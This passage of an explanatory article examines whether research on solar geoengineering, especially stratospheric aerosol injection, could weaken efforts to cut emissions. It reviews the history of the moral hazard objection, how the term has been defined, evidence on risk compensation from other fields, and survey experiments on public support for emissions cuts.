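# Moral hazard and mitigation deterrence objections to solar geoengineering research

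## Solar geoengineering and the worry about studying it

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), means deliberately reflecting a little more sunlight back to space to keep the Earth cooler than greenhouse gases would otherwise make it. Nobody does this on a scale that affects the global climate. Research consists mostly of computer modelling, with some laboratory work and a few small outdoor experiments.

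Many objections to solar geoengineering concern the effects of using it, such as changed rainfall, damage to the ozone layer, and conflict between states. Another objection is that research could do harm even if no country ever used the technology. Critics fear that people who expect a way of cooling the planet will put less effort into mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions. This effect is usually called moral hazard or mitigation deterrence, terms that overlap but are not identical.

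### How aerosols would cool the planet

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), which puts reflective particles, or gases that turn into them, into the upper atmosphere. SAI is cheaper, technically easier and better understood than other techniques, according to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing note for members of Parliament from the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST).

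MIT Technology Review's *A Cheap and Easy Plan to Stop Global Warming* (2013) described a version of solar geoengineering that the physicist David Keith considered feasible. Modified business jets would climb to about 20 kilometres over the tropics and spray fine droplets of sulphuric acid, which would form sulphate particles. Winds in the stratosphere spread such particles around the globe, and they last there for a year or more, whereas rain washes them out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. They eventually sink, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them.

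Volcanoes do something similar. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, it threw roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas turned into a haze of sulphate droplets that covered most of the planet, and in 1992 the average surface temperature fell by about 0.5°C. Within a few years the haze cleared and the cooling ended.

The Pinatubo eruption is good evidence that sulphate in the stratosphere cools the Earth quickly. It is a limited guide to SAI, because a single pulse shows little about the effects of spraying for decades. The eruption also had side effects, including a loss of ozone. In *Geoengineering the Climate*, Keith (2000) suggested that researchers can estimate the damage from an engineered release by analogy with eruptions, where the engineered release is about as large as the natural one.

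The particles would offset some of the heat trapped by carbon dioxide by letting in less sunlight, but the carbon dioxide would remain in the air and keep trapping heat. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification policy briefing summary* uses the word "mask" for this effect. The offset would not be exact, because sunlight and greenhouse gases act differently across regions and seasons. Dimming the sun would also do almost nothing about ocean acidification, in which carbon dioxide absorbed by seawater forms carbonic acid and makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons and shells.

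### Why postponed cuts do lasting harm

A large part of each tonne of carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. The warming that it causes therefore follows, in something close to a straight line, the total that people have emitted since industrialisation began. It depends much less on when they emitted it. In symbols:

ΔT ≈ k × E

Here ΔT is the warming, E is cumulative carbon dioxide emissions and k is a constant. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put k at about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

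Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly the present rate, and plans to cut that to zero along a straight line. If it waits ten years and then follows the same line, it emits an extra 400 billion tonnes and ends up about 0.18°C warmer. The extra warming would remain after emissions reached zero, and reversing it would require removing carbon dioxide from the air, which would be slow and expensive at that scale.

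This is why critics of the research worry about governments delaying emissions cuts, as well as abandoning them. If a government postpones cuts because it expects a technical remedy, and the remedy does not work, the government cannot undo the delay.

Even if stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) worked, a world that relied on it in place of emissions cuts would have to keep spraying for a very long time, because aerosols last a year or two and carbon dioxide lasts for centuries. If large-scale spraying stopped while carbon dioxide was still high, the particles would fall out and the warming they had hidden would appear rapidly. Researchers call this termination shock. If aerosols were hiding 1°C of warming, much of it could arrive within a decade or two, several times faster than the planet is warming now, and plants, animals and farmers would have little time to adjust.

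A pause of a few months would not cause the shock, because the particles already aloft would keep reflecting sunlight. It would take a long stoppage, for instance after a war or a political collapse, with no other country willing to take over. The size of the shock depends on how much warming the aerosols offset, and so on how much carbon dioxide has built up, which means weaker mitigation would make a stoppage more dangerous.

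### The objection as a chain of causes

In its simplest form the objection runs as follows:

1. Researchers study solar geoengineering and publish what they find.
2. Other people come to believe that the world has a fallback if emissions cuts fail.
3. Those people put less effort into mitigation, or put it off.
4. More carbon dioxide accumulates than would have done without the research.

Three causal links join these four steps, and researchers can test each one separately. Write R for research, B for belief in a fallback, E for mitigation effort and C for carbon dioxide. If research acts only through belief, its effect on carbon dioxide is a product:

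dC/dR = (dB/dR) × (dE/dB) × (dC/dE)

The last term is negative because more effort means less carbon dioxide. The objection holds only if the first term is positive and the second is negative. If just one of those two has the opposite sign, research lowers emissions. Because the terms multiply, the whole effect is small if any term is close to zero, even if the others are large.

It is uncertain whether research on solar geoengineering would weaken or strengthen efforts to cut emissions, because research can make a fallback look worse. Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker made this point in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, a 2021 article for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, using the example of ocean iron fertilisation, a proposal to feed iron to algae so that they would draw carbon dioxide out of the air. The proposal attracted wide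 attention after 1988, and opponents of field trials raised the same fears that people now raise about stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). More than a dozen experiments then cast doubt on whether the method worked, and policymakers and funders largely turned to other things.

The case proves that dB/dR can be negative, but not that it will be for SAI, as Bodansky and Parker acknowledged. Iron fertilisation did badly in its tests, while research on SAI has so far given a more mixed picture. POST reports that some forms of solar geoengineering might reduce climate risk globally if governments used them alongside other climate policies, while perhaps increasing it in some regions. That could encourage a policymaker.

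Surveys, laboratory games and economic models mostly address whether believing in a fallback changes the effort to cut emissions. The answer may depend on who holds the belief. A citizen, a finance minister, a rival government and an oil company have different reasons to care about a fallback, so a result for one does not carry over to the others. Some people may even find the idea alarming and want faster cuts.

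At the final link, less effort to cut emissions does not necessarily mean more carbon dioxide is emitted. Where a binding cap limits emissions, a drop in public enthusiasm for cutting them may have no effect until the cap is due for renewal. But a small change in the views of the few officials who set the cap could have a large effect.

### Where the objection came from

Scientists discussed deliberately changing the climate long before they began to worry about doing so. According to Keith, weather and climate modification was a central part of atmospheric research in the 1950s and 1960s and a priority for both the United States and the Soviet Union. Perhaps the earliest proposal to offset industrial warming by cooling the planet came from the Soviet Union in 1964.

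By the 1990s, climate change had become a political issue, and Keith describes a vigorous debate among policy analysts about whether public reports on it should mention geoengineering. Some feared that policymakers would take geoengineering too seriously and defer emissions cuts. The objection was therefore already circulating when Keith named it "moral hazard", an insurance term for the way cover can encourage people to take risks. He asked whether "mere knowledge" of a cheap and low-risk method would weaken the political will to act.

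The same article gives an economic reason to think that it might. Keith estimated that putting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere would cost less than a dollar per equivalent tonne of carbon, whereas cutting emissions by more than about half would cost between $100 and $500 a tonne. The cost of further cuts also rises steeply, while the cost of reflecting more sunlight hardly rises. Keith thought the comparison largely irrelevant to real decisions because it ignores side effects and who bears them. But he also wrote that a fallback allows more confidence in a moderate response to climate change, since it could be used if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. On that reasoning, a prudent planner might ease off on cutting emissions, and the worry is that people will do so because they are counting on a fallback that then fails.

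Keith added a case in which the technology itself is a good idea. A treaty lets carbon dioxide peak at 600 parts per million and then requires countries to bring it below 450. The coalition behind the treaty is barely strong enough to hold it together. Someone then proposes a temporary sunshade in space to limit the damage during the peak. Even if the sunshade is worth having, the proposal may give wavering members an excuse to retreat from the cuts they agreed to.

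Little research followed until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, published an essay on injecting sulphur into the stratosphere. He started from a dilemma about air pollution. Sulphate from power stations and factories kills many people, but it also reflects sunlight, so cleaning it up exposes warming that the pollution had masked. Hamilton (2011), in *Ethical Anxieties About Geoengineering*, quotes Crutzen's view that emissions cuts were "by far the preferred way" out of this dilemma, and that attempts at them had been "grossly unsuccessful". Crutzen offered the injections as a possible response to that failure.

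The journal *Climatic Change* printed the essay with several replies, whose titles show roughly what was in dispute. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote on "encouraging research and overseeing implementation". Jeffrey Kiehl, a climate modeller, asked whether geoengineering treated the symptom over the cause. Mark Lawrence, an atmospheric chemist, called his reply "To Speak or Not to Speak".

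Lawrence and Crutzen (2017), in *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification*, recalled that research had been limited before the early 2000s and that the 2006 publications changed this. Large national and international projects followed, as did several assessment reports. They asked in the paper's full title whether breaking the taboo was "a moral hazard, or a moral imperative". Some of the taboo remains. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, told O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*, that geoengineering had been "pretty taboo for a long time", and that people had typically seen it as a way to deter mitigation.

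The objection has had practical effects too. In 2021 the organisers of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment that would have released tiny quantities of particles over Sweden, postponed it under pressure from Indigenous and activist groups. The opponents worried about where the experiment might lead. Bodansky and Parker observed that nobody thought the release itself would hurt the environment. Harvard later cancelled the project.

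### How much research there is now

POST puts worldwide funding for solar geoengineering research at around $340 million from 2007 to 2025, about half of it public money. *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026), by the solar geoengineering information service SRM360, gives a lower total of $267 million through 2025, including $87.5 million from governments. It lists a further $154 million committed from 2026 onwards.

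The two totals differ mainly in government money, and timing may be part of the reason. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, from the campaign group behind Geoengineering Monitor, counts the whole of a large multi-year British award under 2025, while SRM360 places most of the British money in later years. If POST's figure also counts the whole award under 2025, that would explain much of the gap. SRM360's *SRM Funding Tracker* also describes its count as conservative.

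Both counts show rapid recent growth. SRM360 finds $214 million in funding for 2021–2025, up from $19.1 million for 2011–2015. The US-Israeli start-up Stardust Solutions alone has raised $75 million, or 28% of all funding to date. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the European Union added a €35 million tender in October 2026 for work on detecting solar geoengineering by others.

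Funding for solar geoengineering research averaged about $44 million a year in 2021–2025, roughly 0.002% of what the world invested in clean energy in 2025. At this size, the research cannot be taking a noticeable amount of money away from mitigation. If it weakens mitigation, it must do so by changing what people expect.

The UK is now the largest government funder. SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* lists £56.8 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state-backed funder of high-risk science, and £10.5 million from the Natural Environment Research Council for modelling. Some of ARIA's money goes to related ideas such as thickening sea ice. ARIA's programme includes five small outdoor experiments. Experiments of that class release between a kilogram and a tonne of material, if any, according to POST, and the eruption of Pinatubo released millions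 of times more.

Kerry McCarthy, then a junior energy minister, told Parliament in July 2025 that the government, which funds this work, was not in favour of using SRM and had no plans to deploy it (McCarthy, 2025, *Geoengineering*). The online tracker *Governance and Policy* records a similar official position dated 29 September 2026, under which the government supports responsible research into risks and impacts and says that nothing can substitute for cutting emissions. The Council of the European Union had gone further in April, calling for a moratorium on deployment, and some governments and campaigners also want to prohibit research.

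Britain has combined research with mitigation before. Bodansky and Parker point out that its leaders received a detailed report on geoengineering from the Royal Society in 2009 and then funded three solar geoengineering projects, which ended in 2014. By 2021, UK carbon emissions had fallen by more than 30% since the report, and the country had set a legally binding net zero target. Bodansky and Parker concede that nobody knows what would have happened without the research. Worldwide funding for such research was also tiny in those years, so the British experience is weak evidence about today's larger programmes.

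## What moral hazard and mitigation deterrence mean

Nineteenth-century insurers coined the term "moral hazard" but did not agree on its meaning. Some used it for customers who burned down their own property to collect the insurance money, and others for customers who were careless. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) quotes a writer who complained in 1885 that the term involved "rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception". Economists later narrowed it to changes in behaviour that insurance causes and the insurer cannot detect. For example, the owner of an insured building may decide against an expensive fire protection system, even with no thought of arson.

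### Does solar geoengineering fit the insurance meaning?

Moral hazard arises in insurance because the insurer agrees to bear a customer's losses in exchange for a premium but cannot watch what the customer does. A society that considers solar geoengineering for itself has no insurer. If today's emitters do less to cut emissions because they expect aerosols to protect them, and the aerosols fail, the loss falls largely on people living later, who received no premium and did not agree to bear it.

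In the standard insurance case, the customer understands the policy, but the insurer cannot fully observe the customer's behavior. Emissions are easier to observe, because governments publish them and others can check the figures roughly against energy statistics. People are more likely to be wrong about how much protection geoengineering offers. Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, feared that they would mistake it for a "comprehensive insurance policy" against climate change.

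The term "moral hazard" fits better when one party supplies the technology and another responds to it. If one government pays for aerosols and its neighbour then emits more, the neighbour has shifted a cost onto somebody else. The fit is still imperfect because the extra emissions are visible rather than hidden.

For these reasons the economists Gernot Wagner and Christine Merk call the term a misnomer. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* (2019), they argue that the worry is closer to a lack of self-control than to a problem between an insurer and a customer. They prefer "crowding out", partly because "moral hazard" makes any trade-off between solar geoengineering and emissions cuts look like a moral failing. They compare the trade-off to that of a patient who is prescribed statins and may then exercise a little less. This could be reasonable for somebody who already exercises enough,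 but most people don't, and the pill may give them another excuse not to. The prescription may also frighten them into starting to exercise, which Wagner and Merk call "crowding in".

They describe crowding out as "clearly real", but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. They rely mainly on the logic of trade-offs and on the expectation that fossil fuel interests will exploit the idea, and an experiment they cite found weak crowding in, the opposite effect.

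Other writers have changed the name again. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement*, for example, avoids "deterrence" because the word suggests a threat. Changing the name does not settle who is reacting to solar geoengineering or whether the reaction is a mistake.

### Five effects that share a name

At least five different effects go by these names.

| Effect | Example | Who acts, and what they know | Would less mitigation be a mistake? |
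|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance moral hazard | A town skimps on flood defences because the national government has promised to pay for flood damage | The town takes the risk and the government bears the loss. The town knows how careful it is being, and the government does not | Not for the town, but wasteful for the town and the government together |
| Risk compensation | A household hears about aerosols and stops trying to save energy | The people who expect protection also take the risk. They know their own behaviour but may misjudge the protection | Yes, if they overrate the protection or push the risk onto others |
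| Rational substitution | A government with the best possible climate policy trims its cuts because aerosols have lowered the expected damage | A well-informed planner who counts every cost | No |
| Political obstruction | A coal company that has always opposed a carbon tax cites solar geoengineering as a reason to delay it | An organised interest, which may know that the technology is a poor substitute | Yes for the public, though the company gets what it wanted |
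| System-wide mitigation deterrence | Modellers put aerosols into scenarios, officials use the scenarios to set looser targets, and investors build gas plants to match | Many people and institutions, each of which sees only part of the process | Usually, if the technology arrives late, works badly or never arrives |

Defenders of solar geoengineering stress the case of rational substitution. Reynolds, in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation concern* (2015), argued from the basic economics of substitutes that reducing mitigation in response to solar geoengineering could leave people and the environment better off. Such substitution is common in climate policy. Aldy, in *Solar Climate Intervention*, a 2021 letter, pointed out that investing in solar panels lowers the emissions savings from energy efficiency, and nobody objects to this.

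Aldy also saw that the argument has limited force in practice because it describes a government whose mitigation is already optimal. Suppose the best policy would cut emissions by 80% by 2050 without solar geoengineering and by 70% with it, and that a government is on course for 50%. Even with solar geoengineering, the government would fall 20 percentage points short of the best policy, and easing off to 45% would make its policy worse. Aldy drew a different conclusion from the same premise, which was that if governments are not optimising now, there is little reason to expect them to respond to solar geoengineering by optimising.

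People can obstruct climate policy without anyone holding a mistaken belief. In *Schrödinger's SRM* (2014), Duncan McLaren, a climate justice researcher at Lancaster University, described how opponents of climate policy retreat from denying that the climate is changing to denying that humans are the cause, then that warming is bad, and then that it is worth spending money on. When those arguments fail, they are left with solar geoengineering. McLaren thought that politicians "across the spectrum", tired of fights over climate policy, would also welcome a cheaper option. A survey of public attitudes would not detect this effect, because the people responsible already wanted less mitigation.

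System-wide deterrence is harder to attribute to any particular actor. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018), in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, define mitigation deterrence as the prospect that introducing or even considering another climate intervention will reduce or delay mitigation. This definition covers both deliberate and accidental effects, including every effect in the table. Markusson et al. call deterrence "not inherently problematic", since some of it may do no harm.

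Markusson and colleagues object that economists, psychologists and philosophers have mostly pictured a single decision-maker who compares two technologies and may make a mistake, which better information would correct. They think that institutions, habits of analysis and financial interests shape the comparison before anyone makes it. Markets, for example, favour technologies whose effects people can count in a standard unit and trade, and this hides the ways in which one technology is a poor replacement for another. A technology may even protect existing investments best while it is still a promise, because nobody has to pay for it yet. The paper is theoretical, and its main case is carbon dioxide removal (CDR). It gives reasons to look for deterrence beyond individual choices, but contains no estimate of how much there is.

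### When less mitigation does harm

None of the five effects is wrong by definition, a point the philosopher Benjamin Hale made against critics of geoengineering. *Moral Hazards and Geoengineering*, his slides for a 2010 workshop, lists 15 different moral hazard arguments, and he returned to the subject in a 2012 chapter, *The World that Would Have Been*. Some of the arguments concern consequences, such as countries free-riding on one another or companies capturing their regulators. Others concern character and hold that geoengineering would encourage hubris or extravagance, or would spare humanity a moral education it needs.

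Hale argued that "there is nothing inherently moral about the moral hazard", so each moral hazard argument needs a separate reason for thinking the behaviour wrong. One such argument is that geoengineering lets people abdicate responsibility for their emissions. Hale replied that if geoengineering removes the harm, it also removes the wrong, unless something besides harm makes emitting wrong. Critics who think something does must defend that view, which many supporters of geoengineering will reject.

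Hale's reply works against the arguments about character but is weaker against those about consequences, because it depends on geoengineering removing the harm. Someone who thinks aerosols would remove only part of the harm, or might never be available, can object to weaker mitigation without holding any particular view about vice or responsibility.

McLaren developed this kind of objection in a 2016 article in *Earth's Future*, "Mitigation deterrence and the 'moral hazard' of solar radiation management". As Markusson and colleagues summarise his argument, two things make deterrence both likely and harmful.

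One risk is that people overestimate how well solar geoengineering can substitute for emissions cuts. Let *p* be its perceived value as a substitute and *a* its actual value, where 1 means it fully replaces the cuts and 0 means it replaces none of them. A high *p* tempts people to cut emissions less, and a low *a* means they are worse off if they do. Harm is therefore greatest when *p* is well above *a*. People lose little if both values are high, even though they cut less, and they are not tempted to cut less if both are low.

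The other is the range of goals that mitigation serves. Closing a coal power station lowers future temperatures, slows ocean acidification and cleans the local air. Governments may also want emissions cuts to create jobs, build new industries or place the burden on the countries that gained most from fossil fuels. Aerosols would do nothing for most of these aims. So *a* may be fairly high for a government that cares only about the global average temperature, and much lower for one that also cares about health and fairness.

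Two people can therefore agree on all the climate science and still disagree about whether a given amount of deterrence is harmful. The worst combination is probably a public with broad goals and officials who judge every option by temperature alone. The officials will think solar geoengineering is a good substitute for mitigation, and the public will lose things it values that the officials didn't consider.

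### Is the framing itself a problem?

Some researchers think that arguing about moral hazard does harm. Shayegh (2019), in *Geoengineering is no climate fix*, warned that the label could be counterproductive, and Jebari and colleagues made a fuller case. They argue that an insurer can do little except set a policy's terms and price, so it has to take the customer's carelessness more or less as given. Governments have other tools. If a sea wall makes people complacent about emissions, a government can build the wall and tighten its emissions policy at the same time. So even if an intervention would deter mitigation, governments shouldn't necessarily reject it.

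They add that talk of moral hazard may encourage people to trade mitigation for geoengineering by presenting the two as alternatives. In that sense, they write, the framing "is itself a moral hazard". They call this claim plausible but do not test it.

They propose "risk-response feedback" instead. Analysts would compare whole packages of policies rather than single technologies. For each package, they would trace and add up the direct effects on the climate and the indirect effects on how people, companies and governments behave. They would treat deterrence as one of several possible responses, and could look for extra measures to counter it. For CDR, for example, McLaren and others have suggested setting separate targets for emissions cuts and for removal, so that progress on removal cannot excuse a shortfall in cuts.

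The proposal is sensible, though Jebari and colleagues agree that it may seem obvious. But part of their case does not carry over to solar geoengineering. They say the world can no longer choose between options, because scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rely on both deep emissions cuts and carbon removal. This does not apply to aerosols, because those scenarios do not show that the world needs them too.

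The critics mainly answer that a government can offset deterrence with stricter policy only if it wants to, and they worry about governments that do not. Markusson and colleagues doubt that telling policymakers to treat a technology as a supplement will be enough, given the interests involved. In *Solar Climate Intervention*, the set of letters in Issues in Science and Technology that includes Aldy's, a Lancaster research fellow similarly complained that defenders of research focus on how individuals react and neglect political and systemic effects. The fellow wanted research to proceed under binding international rules that governments agree on beforehand, rather than be banned or left unregulated.

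### Risk compensation in cars and medicine

Researchers who have measured risk compensation in other fields often find less of it than the theory might suggest. The best-known exception is the economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). From the mid-1960s, American regulators made carmakers fit seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to project how many people would have died without the rules, and found that the actual number was no lower. He concluded that changes in behaviour had cancelled out nearly all of the benefit. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians were dying.

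Later studies of seat belts did not support this. Adrian Lund and Paul Zador (1984) observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after a belt law took effect and found no shift towards riskier driving. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states as belt use rose under new laws. They found that belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the federal road safety agency had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless.

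Bertran Auvert and colleagues (2005) found a little risk compensation in a trial of male circumcision in South Africa. They randomly assigned 3,274 young men to circumcision either at once or at the end of the trial. In one follow-up period, the circumcised men reported an average of 5.9 sexual contacts, against 5.0 in the other group. Even so, 20 of them caught HIV during the trial, compared with 49 of the others, a reduction of about 60%. Adjusting for differences in behaviour raised the estimated protection only to 61%. Nobody knew for certain at the time that circumcision protected men, so these men had less reason to relax their precautions than men who know it today.

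Reynolds called the general evidence on moral hazard and risk compensation inconclusive. Lin, who also drew on research into psychology and cultural attitudes, thought geoengineering would probably undermine mitigation. Studies of cars and medicine cannot settle the disagreement, because careless drivers endanger themselves, while most of the harm from a person's emissions falls on others. People may therefore be more willing to take risks with the climate.

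Wagner and Merk argue that opposing seat belts, condoms, health insurance or fire brigades because of moral hazard would have been counterproductive, since all four have saved lives. But a seat belt protects the driver as soon as it is fitted, so it still makes driving much safer even if the driver becomes slightly less careful. Research on solar geoengineering does not itself cool the planet. If it weakens mitigation, the harm begins at once, while the benefit depends on whether the research improves later decisions. The seat belt comparison therefore suits a working technology better than research on one.

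### The baseline problem

Peltzman's result rested on his estimate of how many people would have died without the regulations. Any claim about deterrence needs a similar estimate. If M₀ is the mitigation that would have happened without the research and M₁ is the mitigation that did happen, then:

deterrence = M₀ − M₁

Only M₁ is observable. Emissions may fall quickly in a country that funds the research, but they might have fallen faster without it. They may also rise for reasons unrelated to solar geoengineering. The same problem applies to older options. SRM360 says it is "difficult to tell" whether the world would have cut emissions faster if it had permanently sidelined adaptation and CDR.

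Researchers can estimate M₀, the amount of mitigation that would happen without solar geoengineering research, in several ways. Experimenters can tell a random half of a group about solar geoengineering and use the other half as the baseline, which works for opinions and small choices but not for national policy. Modellers can simulate mitigation with and without the research, but they have to assume how people would behave in each case. Historians can study real governments, but they can't observe what those governments would have done if nobody had done the research.

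M₀ is also easy to confuse with the mitigation that ought to happen. In the earlier example, the best policy with solar geoengineering was a 70% cut, but the government was heading for 50%, so M₀ was 50%. If the government slips to 45%, it is 25 points short of the best policy, but deterrence is only 5 points. Research could be to blame for at most those 5 points.

The right baseline also depends on the decision. If governments stop funding research, people will still know that volcanic eruptions cool the planet and that scientists have proposed imitating them. For a decision about research, M₀ is therefore the amount of mitigation that would occur if people knew about solar geoengineering but understood it less well.

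## Does learning about solar geoengineering lower public support for emissions cuts?

Most moral hazard experiments study ordinary citizens, who are easy to recruit. Most citizens know little about solar geoengineering, so participants who are given nothing to read about it can serve as the baseline.

Six research teams in Germany, Britain and the United States have compared people given neutral descriptions of solar geoengineering with people given none. None found a clear drop in support for emissions cuts. Two reported a rise, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from their headline figures.

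### How the experiments work

Researchers recruit people online and randomly assign them to groups. One group reads a short account of solar geoengineering, usually stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), with some of its risks and benefits. Another group reads nothing extra, or a text on another topic. Everyone then answers the same questions or makes the same choice, such as how to vote on a carbon tax or how much to give to a climate charity.

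Because chance decides who reads what, the groups should start out alike, on average, in their politics, income and concern about the climate. The effect of the information is then:

effect = average of the informed group − average of the comparison group

The moral hazard objection predicts a negative effect. If the effect is positive, learning about solar geoengineering makes people support emissions cuts more.

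Chance alone can also make two groups differ. Researchers report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as theirs if the information had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. They may also give a 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

A text about aerosols has to mention global warming, and that reminder could make people more willing to act on it. If the comparison group reads nothing, an experiment cannot separate the effect of reading about aerosols from the effect of the reminder.

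### Carbon offsets in Germany and taxes in Britain

For *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015) gave members of a German online panel €10 each in spring 2015. Participants could use the money to buy carbon offsets, which pay for emissions cuts elsewhere, at €1 for 50 kg of carbon dioxide. They kept whatever they did not spend as credit in their panel accounts.

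All participants first read about climate change. One group read nothing else, a second also read about SAI, and a third read more about climate change, in a text as long as the one on SAI. Comparing the second and third groups made it possible to tell whether people were reacting to the information about SAI or just to reading more.

People who read only the basic text bought 4.00 offsets on average, those who read the longer climate text bought 4.22, and those who read about SAI bought 4.59. These differences were not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education, sense of moral obligation and several other factors, Merk and colleagues estimated that the SAI text raised purchases by 0.77 offsets, or about 39 kg of carbon dioxide per person (p = 0.011). The longer climate text had almost no effect.

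*Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* (Fairbrother, 2016) surveyed a nationally representative sample in Britain about taxes on polluting energy. A brief introduction to solar geoengineering did not change most people's willingness to pay these taxes or their trust in climate science, although trust rose among political conservatives who had answered the tax question first.

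Fairbrother took this as partial support for the idea that conservatives distrust climate science because they dislike the regulation that seems to follow from it. A response to warming that does not depend on taxes might make the science easier to accept. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values affect people's views of science, had reported something similar from an experiment in the US and the UK. Its researchers found no support for moral hazard and thought that information about geoengineering might reduce polarisation over climate science. But greater trust in the science does not necessarily lead to greater support for emissions cuts.

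### A carbon tax vote, and a problem with adjusting the results

In a June 2020 experiment reported in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 American adults about a specific policy, a national carbon tax. The tax would start at $15 a tonne, cost the average person about $10 a month and pay for clean energy and local projects. Half of the respondents had just read a summary of solar geoengineering.

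In the informed group, 68.7% said they would vote for the tax, compared with 65.5% in the comparison group, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.172). With adjustments, the estimated effect was 3.5 percentage points (p = 0.040), and Cherry and colleagues concluded that the information had increased support. Because the comparison group read no extra text, they could not separate the effect of the summary's content from the effect of reading more about the climate.

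Both positive findings therefore became significant only after adjustment. Damian Antoan and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced messaging about solar geoengineering does not reduce average support for emissions reductions*, objected that the main analyses in these two studies had adjusted for answers that people gave after reading the information. Reading the information can change people's opinions, so an analysis that holds those opinions constant may remove part of the effect it is meant to measure. Adjusting for age does not cause this problem, because the information cannot change a person's age.

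The German experiment shows how this could happen. Merk and colleagues adjusted for how morally obliged people felt to help mitigate climate change, which they asked about after people had read the texts. In their analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in this feeling went with 0.78 more offsets. If the SAI text had weakened the feeling by a third of a standard deviation, people would have bought about 0.26 fewer offsets, as the moral hazard objection predicts, but the adjusted estimate would not show this drop. There is no evidence that this happened, and the error could also run in the opposite direction. Cherry and colleagues have a similar problem, because they adjusted for how effective people thought the carbon tax would be and asked about that after the vote.

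The unadjusted figures avoid this difficulty but give weaker evidence. The German difference of 0.59 offsets has a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 1.3, calculated from the published group averages. The American difference of 3.2 points has an interval of about −1 to 8, if the two groups were the same size. Both results lean towards the reverse effect but are compatible with no effect. A large drop in either measure is unlikely.

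The raw averages still leave out nearly half the participants. Of the 1,262 Germans who completed the experiment, Merk and colleagues analysed 658. They dropped 375 for finishing in under 12 minutes, which they considered too fast to have read the material, 19 for giving identical answers to whole blocks of questions, and 210 for answering "don't know" to an important question. If the SAI text affected who rushed or felt unsure, the remaining groups were no longer quite comparable.

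### The difference between "not significant" and "negligible"

*In search of weakened resolve* (Austin and Converse, 2021) reports eight experiments, with 2,514 people in total, that tested whether realistic information about climate engineering, including carbon dioxide removal, weakened people's commitment to mitigation. It did not find "compelling evidence of strong or reliable effects". *Geoengineering and Licensing* (Austin, 2020), a master's thesis from the same project, had reported seven experiments with the same outcome. Neither people's sense of urgency about mitigation nor their motivation to behave in environmentally friendly ways clearly fell after they read neutral texts.

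There were many experiments, but each was fairly small. The 2021 total averages about 314 people per experiment, or 157 per group if there were two equal groups. An experiment of that size will usually detect an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations but will often miss one of 0.1. Consistent failures to find an effect therefore make a large one unlikely, but they do not show that the effect is zero.

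Equivalence testing addresses this problem. Researchers first decide how large an effect would have to be to matter, then test whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction.

Suppose that a change of less than 3 percentage points in support for a carbon tax would not matter, and that two surveys each find that information about aerosols lowers support by 1 point. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from sampling, is 3 points in the smaller survey and 1 point in the larger one. Neither result is statistically significant, because a 1-point drop is no larger than the standard error in either survey.

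The equivalence test asks how far each estimate lies from the two limits, −3 and +3:

- In the larger survey, the estimate is (−1 + 3) / 1 = 2 standard errors above the lower limit and (3 + 1) / 1 = 4 below the upper one. Both distances exceed the 1.64 needed at the 5% level, so the effect is negligible by the chosen standard.
- In the smaller survey, the distances are only 0.67 and 1.33 standard errors. A drop of 5 points would still fit the data, so the survey is inconclusive.

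A reader who saw only "no significant effect" would find the two surveys equally reassuring. The test result also depends on the limits chosen, and the larger survey would fail too if the limit were 1.5 points instead of 3.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, applied this method in a March 2022 survey of 2,284 Americans. They took unusual care to hide the study's purpose, since people who guess it may give the answers they think the researchers want. Everyone read three short texts and took a quiz on them. Two were about abortion and gene editing, and the third was about solar geoengineering for one group, ordinary mitigation for another and racism for the last.

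Participants earned up to 30 pence from the quiz, which they could keep or give to one of three charities, only one of which was concerned with climate change. They could also click on links to real petitions. The researchers mixed the questions about a carbon tax and about participants cutting their own emissions with questions on other subjects. To encourage honesty, they paid a bonus for answers that were more common than other participants had predicted. Under this scoring method, telling the truth is the best strategy if everyone else does so.

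People who had read about solar geoengineering did not differ significantly from those who had read about racism on any of four measures. In the geoengineering group, 15.4% gave to the climate charity and 15.3% clicked on the climate petition, compared with 14.8% and 15.8% in the other group. Support for a carbon tax, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.71 in the geoengineering group and 3.80 in the other group, and the intention to cut one's own emissions was 3.25 and 3.29, respectively.

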